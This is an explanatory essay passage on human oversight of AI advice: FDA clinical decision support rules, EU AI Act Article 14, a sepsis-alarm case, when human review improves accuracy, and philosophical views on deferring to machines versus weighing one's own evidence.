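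Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing, officials made the boundary less certain by saying that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may pass. They also said that software built on a language model can pass if it enables independent review. Whether it does may be hard to judge, since a language model can write a persuasive case for either of two treatments. The analysts in the farm trial read such arguments and mostly repeated them.

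### General law: the power to disregard

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
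- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act qualifies all of these with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Organisations that use such a system must also ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as the guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. Authority matters because a nurse who expects to be punished for ignoring an alarm can't really disregard it, even if there is a button to silence it.

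These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components.

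### A sepsis alarm under both laws

Suppose a hospital's software reads diagnoses, laboratory results, and the temperatures and pulse rates that nurses record, and sounds an alarm when a patient seems to be developing sepsis. The FDA's guidance includes almost exactly this example.

| Test | Result for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| FDA: no images, signals or repeated measurements | Passes, but would fail if it analysed hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings |
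| FDA: ordinary medical information | Passes, with the same exception |
| FDA: recommendations, not directives | Fails, because an alarm for sepsis is a specific diagnostic output |
| FDA: independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent |
| AI Act: high-risk | Yes, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is likely |
| AI Act: human oversight | Passes if staff understand its limits and can disregard it or switch it off |

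In the United States, the alarm's urgency makes it a regulated medical device, because the FDA doesn't expect the doctor to have time to find the software's mistakes. In Europe, whether or not the alarm is urgent, it must satisfy Article 14, which requires that the doctor be able to disregard it. A doctor with two minutes to decide could still have that power, even though two minutes is too little time for independent review by the FDA's standard.

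What Europe requires may also depend on the date. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that AI medical devices fall under the AI Act as well as device law. For them the duties start in August 2028, a delay that MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* says the industry body recommended. A company that sells its alarm before then and leaves the design unchanged can generally keep selling it without meeting Article 14. The European Commission can also limit Article 14's requirements for devices that already face equally protective ones under device law, and has until August 2027 to specify which.

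An American company might try to avoid regulation by replacing its sepsis alarm with a daily list of patients at risk. Sepsis can kill within hours, so this would reward the company for giving its advice too late. The FDA seems to have anticipated the problem. The software in its heart-risk example has no alarm but still counts as a device because the decision is urgent. But officials also said that software is not a device merely because it is used in acute care, so a company could reasonably remain unsure whether its list would be regulated.

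The Epic Sepsis Model gave no alarm in two-thirds of sepsis cases, and neither independent review nor the power to override helps a patient when the alarm never sounds. Both laws provide for testing in other provisions, US law through the FDA's review of devices and the AI Act through a separate article on accuracy. For a sepsis alarm, those provisions probably matter more than the power to override.

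### Why collision warnings have a different rule

Article 14 protects a person's freedom to disregard the machine, whereas the rule for TCAS takes most of that freedom away. The conflict is smaller than it looks because a pilot is always physically able to refuse an instruction to climb, although the rule permits this only in a few exceptional cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns what overseers are able to do, so a hospital could probably require staff to act on a sepsis alarm unless they recorded a reason not to, much as anaesthetists must justify leaving a breathing tube in place without a carbon dioxide signal. A rule that allowed no exceptions would be hard to reconcile with overseers' power to disregard an output "in any particular situation".

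Urgency is the only part of the case for TCAS that applies fully to the sepsis alarm. Treating sepsis involves nothing equivalent to coordinating two crews.

Whether staff must act on an alert also has to depend on how much harm the action does when the alert is false. About 88 per cent of the Epic model's alerts were false, so a hospital that required antibiotics after every alert would treat about seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it. Requiring a nurse to examine the patient and take blood after the same alerts would be much easier to defend, because a needless blood test does little harm.

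### Safeguard or formality

Independent review lets a doctor use information the software lacks, or notice that a laboratory has mixed up two blood samples. It also lets the doctor consider the patient's wishes, since even a perfect prediction of survival can't show whether the patient thinks a few more months are worth the side effects of treatment.

Review can also make advice worse, as it did for the lung pathologists. Suppose that a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and that a reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong answers but spoils a share f of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

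e × d > (1 − e) × f

If the reviewer corrects half of the system's errors, the highest tolerable value of f falls quickly as the system improves.

| How often the system is wrong | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

The lung pathologists corrected 22 per cent of the AI's errors, but they also changed 7 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. To avoid adding more errors than they removed, they could have changed only 0.5 per cent.

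Review can improve accuracy when a model is used outside its operating domain. If the same pathologists kept the same habits with samples from an unfamiliar laboratory, their review would start to help once the model was wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. Review therefore sacrifices some accuracy when the system is working normally, but protects against its worst failures. A hospital can reduce that loss of accuracy by telling doctors when to suspect the system, which is a good reason for the FDA's advice to flag missing and unexpected data.

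Time pressure makes a proper review less likely, but its effect on trust is less clear. The FDA's guidance treats as fact that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 conference paper. But the countdown in the tumour-cell experiment did not make experts follow the AI's wrong advice more often, and hurried pilots tend to respond to TCAS too weakly. The FDA can justify its rule without the claim about bias, because a doctor who has no time to review the advice can't correct it.

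Article 14 also requires awareness of automation bias, but a warning alone is weak protection. The students Skitka tested did no better when reminded to verify, though training about the two kinds of error helped somewhat.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred, but if the second simply trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, so it is essential that the reviews be separate. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police and border control, although a false match there could lead to an arrest.

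Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires makers to measure whether reviewers improve the results. The FDA says developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but officials at the briefing had no specific recommendations when asked what evidence would be suitable. One useful test would be to give doctors a realistic mixture of right and wrong advice, under normal time pressure, and count the errors they corrected and the right answers they changed to wrong ones. If review did more harm than good, the regulator could demand stronger evidence about the software and limit overrides to stated exceptions, as aviation does with TCAS.

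## Replacing one's own judgement or weighing it: the philosophical dispute

The lung pathologists would have done better if they had simply accepted the AI's predictions, which seems to support the preemption view. But a doctor who knows that two blood samples were swapped should use that knowledge, and this seems to support the total evidence view. Philosophers developed both views for human experts. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists the choice between them among the old questions that AI advice raises again. Bell suggests treating an AI system as if it were a person giving testimony, which lets us use these arguments without first deciding whether the system has beliefs.

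### The track-record argument

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, devised the main argument for preemption, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. For a machine and its user, it goes like this:

1. On questions of this kind, the machine is right more often than the user.
2. If the user mixes their own view with the machine's, they will be right less often than if they just adopted the machine's answer.
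3. The user should form beliefs in whatever way makes them right most often.
4. The user should therefore replace their own reasons with the machine's verdict.

Raz defends the second premise by imagining somebody who first makes up their own mind and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. When the two disagree, the extra weight sometimes changes the person's mind. They make only as many mistakes as the authority in those cases, but as many as before in the rest. They can do as well as the authority only if they defer every time.

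This is correct for a user who has nothing to go on except their own overall verdict. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the user 80 per cent, as in the earlier example, the user is right in only 8 of 206 disagreements. They can't tell which 8, so every disagreement they decide in their own favour lowers their expected accuracy. Suspending judgement whenever the two disagree would avoid the machine's 8 mistakes but give up 198 right answers, and a pilot who has to climb or descend can't suspend judgement at all.

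But users often have evidence as well as a verdict. The disagreements that remain after applying Raz's extra weight tend to be the ones where the user's contrary evidence is strongest. Whether the second premise holds depends on how strong that evidence can get.

### Adding up the evidence

Log-odds make this easy to work out. If a source is right with probability p, its weight is

ln(p / (1 − p))

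where ln is the natural logarithm. Weights from independent sources add up, and sources on opposite sides subtract. A machine that is right 99 per cent of the time has a weight of about 4.6, and a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of about 1.4. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and that the user has some 80 per cent cues that all point against the machine.

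| Independent cues against the machine | Their total weight | Chance that the machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 96% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 86% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 61% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 28% |

Three such cues can't outweigh the machine, but four can, so the second premise is false as a general claim. In 10,000 questions, the machine alone makes 100 mistakes. If the user always has four cues and overrules the machine only when all four oppose it, they will overrule it about 57 times and be right in 41 of them, leaving about 75 mistakes.

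Suppose instead that the user overrules the machine whenever at least three of the four cues oppose it. This rule sounds only slightly bolder, but it raises the number of mistakes to about 287. When the machine is this good, weighing the evidence somewhat badly adds far more mistakes than the few that perfect weighing would prevent. A defender of preemption could therefore concede that the second premise is false of ideal reasoners but keep it as a generalisation about people.

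### Signs that share a cause

The weights add up only if the cues are independent. Misting and chest rise are not independent, because the same misplaced tube can produce both. If the chest rises nearly every time the tube mists, seeing both gives a doctor little more reason to doubt a flat carbon dioxide trace than seeing the misting alone, though the doctor may feel they have two reasons. Misting is also weak evidence, because it is so common with tubes in the gullet that its weight would be only about 0.4 even if every correctly placed tube misted.

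Shared causes can also ruin a much better set of cues. Suppose that each of the four cues is still right 80 per cent of the time, but half of its errors come from a condition that misleads all four together. This condition is present in 10 per cent of cases, and otherwise each cue goes wrong independently one time in nine. The chance that all four are right is

0.9 × (8/9)⁴ ≈ 0.56

and the chance that all four are wrong is

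0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁴ ≈ 0.10

Their combined weight is therefore ln(0.56/0.10), or about 1.7, instead of the 5.5 it would be if they were independent. The machine is now right about 95 per cent of the time when all four contradict it.

In this example, agreement among four cues is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two. If the shared condition were absent, one of the four would often be wrong by chance, so perfect agreement makes it more likely that the condition is present.

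The machine and its user may rely on some of the same evidence. If a diagnostic system has already taken a patient's fever into account, a doctor who adjusts its answer because of the fever counts the fever twice. The doctor should consider only evidence the system lacked, or judge how well it used the evidence it had, which is much harder.

### Deciding who is an authority

Defenders of preemption answer the four cues by arguing that if a user can reliably pick out some of the machine's mistakes, the machine isn't an authority for that user on those questions, so preemption doesn't apply there.

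The reply saves preemption but makes it less useful. In a standard counterexample, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be surer that this is bad advice than that the doctor is a reliable guide to their health. That seems right, but it means the patient uses their own knowledge about pills to decide whether to treat the doctor as an authority, and preemption was supposed to set that knowledge aside.

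Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that replacing one's own reasons with an authority's is especially problematic for people who already shared the authority's opinion. Suppose a navigator works out a ship's position from the stars and the GPS gives the same position. If the navigator now believes it only because of the GPS, and then learns that the antenna cable is loose, they seem to have no reason left. A defender of preemption can answer that the star sights were only set aside and can be used again once the GPS is discredited. But then the navigator has to keep the sights on record, which in practice is most of what opponents of preemption wanted.

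In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) asks what duties we still have to believe experts if we reject preemption, given that people can abuse authority. Much of the practical question about machines doesn't depend on the answer, since an airline can require its pilots to obey a collision warning whether or not they believe it.

### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

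Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the dispute to AI systems that outperform human experts. Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken the users' reasons into account. AI systems also don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that sometimes reveals an unreliable expert. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of a system that gives no reasons can't explain the resulting diagnosis.

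Lange therefore proposes a version of the total evidence view for AI, in which users should defer unless they have any of four grounds for withholding or revisiting deference.

| Ground | A case where it would have helped | Where it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Ariane 5's reused guidance software | Users may not know the limits, as with collision warnings near the ground |
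| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The Epic Sepsis Model | A single doctor sees too few cases to notice |
| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | The *Royal Majesty*'s Loran-C receiver | The controller over Überlingen also disagreed with TCAS |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | Two swapped blood samples | Users can nearly always find something |

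The third ground is a poor guide for the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen if it makes them pause. They could reasonably have considered their controller comparably reliable, since controllers have excellent records overall, but they had no time to work out whom to believe. Lange's ground works much better for the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers had hours to look into a disagreement.

Despite its name, Lange's proposal doesn't involve much weighing. If none of the four grounds applies, the user just defers, as a preemptionist would. If one does apply, the proposal doesn't specify how far the user's confidence should fall. It is perhaps better described as preemption by default with a list of exceptions. This seems an advantage, since a tired doctor can check four items more reliably than they can add up log-odds.

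When the exception is new evidence, one option Lange suggests is giving it to the AI and asking for an updated assessment. This is often better than adjusting the answer by hand, because the system may judge more accurately how the new fact fits with the rest of the evidence. It won't work if the system can't take that kind of information, or if the new fact is that the system is faulty.

Lange also hopes that active users will keep their skills. That is plausible, but the Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to measure whether they do, since those doctors could always disagree with the software.

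A more radical objection is that an accurate AI system can't be an authority at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, and that the proper expert is a person combined with the AI they have learned to use well. This may be right about the word "expert", but it doesn't tell a pathologist who disagrees with the AI which answer to accept. People also reasonably trust instruments that lack understanding, such as thermometers. Duede's worry that nobody can say where a deep learning model will stop working seems a better reason for caution.

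### Weighing evidence in cloud

The total evidence view appears dangerous for a disoriented pilot to follow. It requires the pilot to weigh all the evidence, including the feeling of turning, which may be much more vivid than a small needle on the panel.

Applied correctly, the weighing view gives the same answer as preemption. If a feeling is about as common in level flight as in a turn, its weight is about ln(1) = 0, however strong it is, so a pilot who weighs the evidence perfectly will ignore the feeling.

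A disoriented pilot is busy and possibly frightened, and the sensation keeps coming back, so they cannot weigh evidence perfectly. They need to weigh it on the ground and follow the result in the air. Preemption works well here as a habit, and the total evidence view explains why.

This solution works only if the pilot can still think. In *Lucky to be rational* (2008), the philosopher Adam Elga points out that people can step back from their perceptions and correct for them, as drivers do when a wing mirror carries a warning that objects are closer than they appear. Stepping back from one's own reasoning is much harder, because one can correct it only with more of the same reasoning.

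### The oxygen-starved pilot

Elga describes a pilot who has done some tricky calculations and is confident of having enough fuel to reach Hawaii. The pilot then notices that the aircraft is high enough to risk *hypoxia*, a shortage of oxygen. Hypoxia impairs reasoning, but the impaired reasoning can seem perfectly good to the person doing it. Elga quotes a warning from a pilots' magazine that victims may feel more confident and relaxed than usual.

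Elga argues that the pilot should become much less confident about the fuel, even if the calculation was flawless. The altitude is evidence that the pilot may have reasoned badly, although it shows nothing about how much fuel is in the tanks.

Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), David Christensen gives the example of a hospital doctor who has been awake for 36 hours but learns this from a nurse only after prescribing a treatment. In another case, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle and then hears that their coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time while feeling normal. If the volunteer has no other way of telling whether they are immune, they should put the chance that their answer is right at only about 20 per cent.

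Higher-order evidence resembles an undercutting defeater but differs in two ways. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall can still think their earlier belief that the wall was red was reasonable, whereas the pilot has to wonder whether their belief was ever reasonable. Higher-order evidence also depends on who is thinking. A colleague on the ground with the same fuel figures has no reason to doubt their own calculation just because the pilot is short of oxygen.

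The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version in which pilots doing such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time. Suppose the aircraft also has a fuel computer that is right 99 per cent of the time, and it disagrees with the pilot. If the pilot were right 95 per cent of the time, as they might be on the ground, the formula for disagreements would give the computer about an 84 per cent chance of being right. At altitude the figure rises to 99 per cent, because the pilot's answer is no better than a coin flip. The case for deferring to the computer is stronger at altitude only because the pilot is less accurate there.

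The pilot mustn't use the disputed calculation to answer the warning. Otherwise they could argue that they must be immune to hypoxia because they worked out that there was enough fuel and, by that same calculation, they were right. Many philosophers conclude that a person in this position has to set aside the reasoning under suspicion, a requirement they call *independence*. Repeating the calculation isn't an independent check either, because the same lack of oxygen could spoil both attempts.

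Independence comes close to preemption, but it has a different basis. The pilot sets their own reasoning aside because there is specific evidence against it, and could return to it after descending and breathing normally for a while. Without that limit, a seller of AI software could argue that customers should defer to the software about everything, since anybody's thinking might be faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen and Katia Vavova avoid this problem by requiring good independent reason to think that one is mistaken, rather than merely a lack of independent proof that one is right. An altitude reading meets this standard, but a general remark that humans make mistakes doesn't.

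Deferring to a machine also takes some thought. A pilot too impaired to calculate the fuel may also type the wrong number into the fuel computer or misread the result. It is much safer to decide beforehand to put on an oxygen mask at a certain altitude, whether or not one feels unwell.

### Can good reasoning survive the warning?

Some philosophers think the pilot who calculated correctly should stay confident. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013), Maria Lasonen-Aarnio discusses a climber who has carefully checked an anchor and rope before a descent and then gets evidence of mild hypoxia. She concludes that a belief can remain rational even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

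The argument starts from a conflict between two good rules. Under the first, the pilot should believe there is enough fuel if the pilot's figures strongly support that conclusion. The figures support it just as strongly after the pilot looks at the altimeter, because hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel the plane has. But the warning of possible hypoxia is supposed to bring in the second rule, under which the pilot should suspend judgement.

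Changing the first rule so that people follow their evidence unless they have reason to think they are impaired doesn't solve the problem, because the pilot could also get evidence that they are misapplying the new rule. That would call for another exception, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio finds problems with ranking the rules, with combining them all into one enormous rule, and with accepting that they sometimes conflict. She thinks it is better to doubt that higher-order evidence defeats beliefs in the way most philosophers suppose.

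Those who agree that the pilot should stay confident disagree about what to do with the warning. Some hold that the pilot should believe that there is enough fuel and also that this belief is probably unreasonable. But after ten such calculations, the pilot could count all ten answers as correct, because they believe each one, and reach the strange conclusion that altitude had never affected them. Others hold that the pilot should dismiss the warning altogether, which looks dogmatic and would be reckless with passengers on board.

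Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether we are assessing a pilot's belief or the instruction pilots should follow. If 100 pilots at this altitude all conclude that they have enough fuel, and only 50 are correct, Lasonen-Aarnio's view lets us say that the 50 who calculated properly hold a rational belief. This is attractive because they made no mistake. But "keep your conclusion if you reasoned well" is useless as an instruction, because all 100 pilots think that they reasoned well. All of them will fly on, and 50 will run out of fuel.

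A policy of landing to refuel makes 50 pilots stop unnecessarily and saves the other 50. Lasonen-Aarnio could accept that policy without changing her view of what is rational to believe. An airline deciding whether its pilots should defer to a machine is choosing a policy for people who can't themselves tell which group they are in. Elga and Christensen give the better guidance for that choice, even if their opponents are right about rational belief.

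### The broken leg

People who aren't impaired sometimes have information that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this in his 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be silly to stick to the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs.

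Meehl did not oppose formulas. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which cites an analysis of 136 later studies. At most 5 per cent of them found clinicians more accurate than formulas, though many of the others found the two about equally accurate. The philosophers Michael Bishop and Trout go further, arguing that experts making important judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a simple formula. Their argument seriously challenges the total evidence view, at least as practical advice, because the extra evidence can make an expert's predictions worse.

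The broken leg is an unusually good exception because anyone can verify it, the formula clearly didn't take it into account, and it almost settles the question by itself. Most reasons for overruling a machine are weaker. On a question with two possible answers, a sign justifies overruling the machine only if it makes the machine more likely to be wrong than right. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the sign must be more than 9 times as common when the machine is wrong as when it is right. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, that figure rises to 99.

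Suppose a doctor feels uneasy about every mistake made by the machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, but also about 5 per cent of its right answers. This would be a remarkable talent, but in 10,000 cases the doctor would feel uneasy about 100 wrong answers and 495 right ones. If they overruled the machine each time they felt uneasy, they would be wrong in about five cases out of six. They would do much better to treat the feeling as a reason to order another test.

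Exceptions also make rationalisation easier, because every case has details that the machine isn't given. If a case has ten such details, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking like a reason to overrule the machine, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will. A user who already dislikes the machine's answer is likely to find that detail.

When researchers let people make exceptions to a formula, people usually made too many, as the lung pathologists did. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and found that clinicians who could depart from a formula introduced more errors than they corrected. The three researchers suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage by making fewer exceptions, but said nobody had tested this properly.

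Some people do overrule algorithms well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They estimated that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of them made exceptions that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, and the evidence suggested that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking recent events. A court that recorded how each judge's exceptions turned out could let some judges depart from the algorithm more freely than others, though it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck.

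Another solution is to agree on the exceptions in advance, as aviation does when it lets a stall warning take priority over TCAS. People can then debate each exception when nobody has a stake in the answer, and the pilot only has to recognise it. The list will leave out some real broken legs. To override the machine in those cases, the user needs a fact that they can check, that the machine didn't have and that would nearly decide the matter on its own. An impression that the professor looked tired this morning would not be enough.
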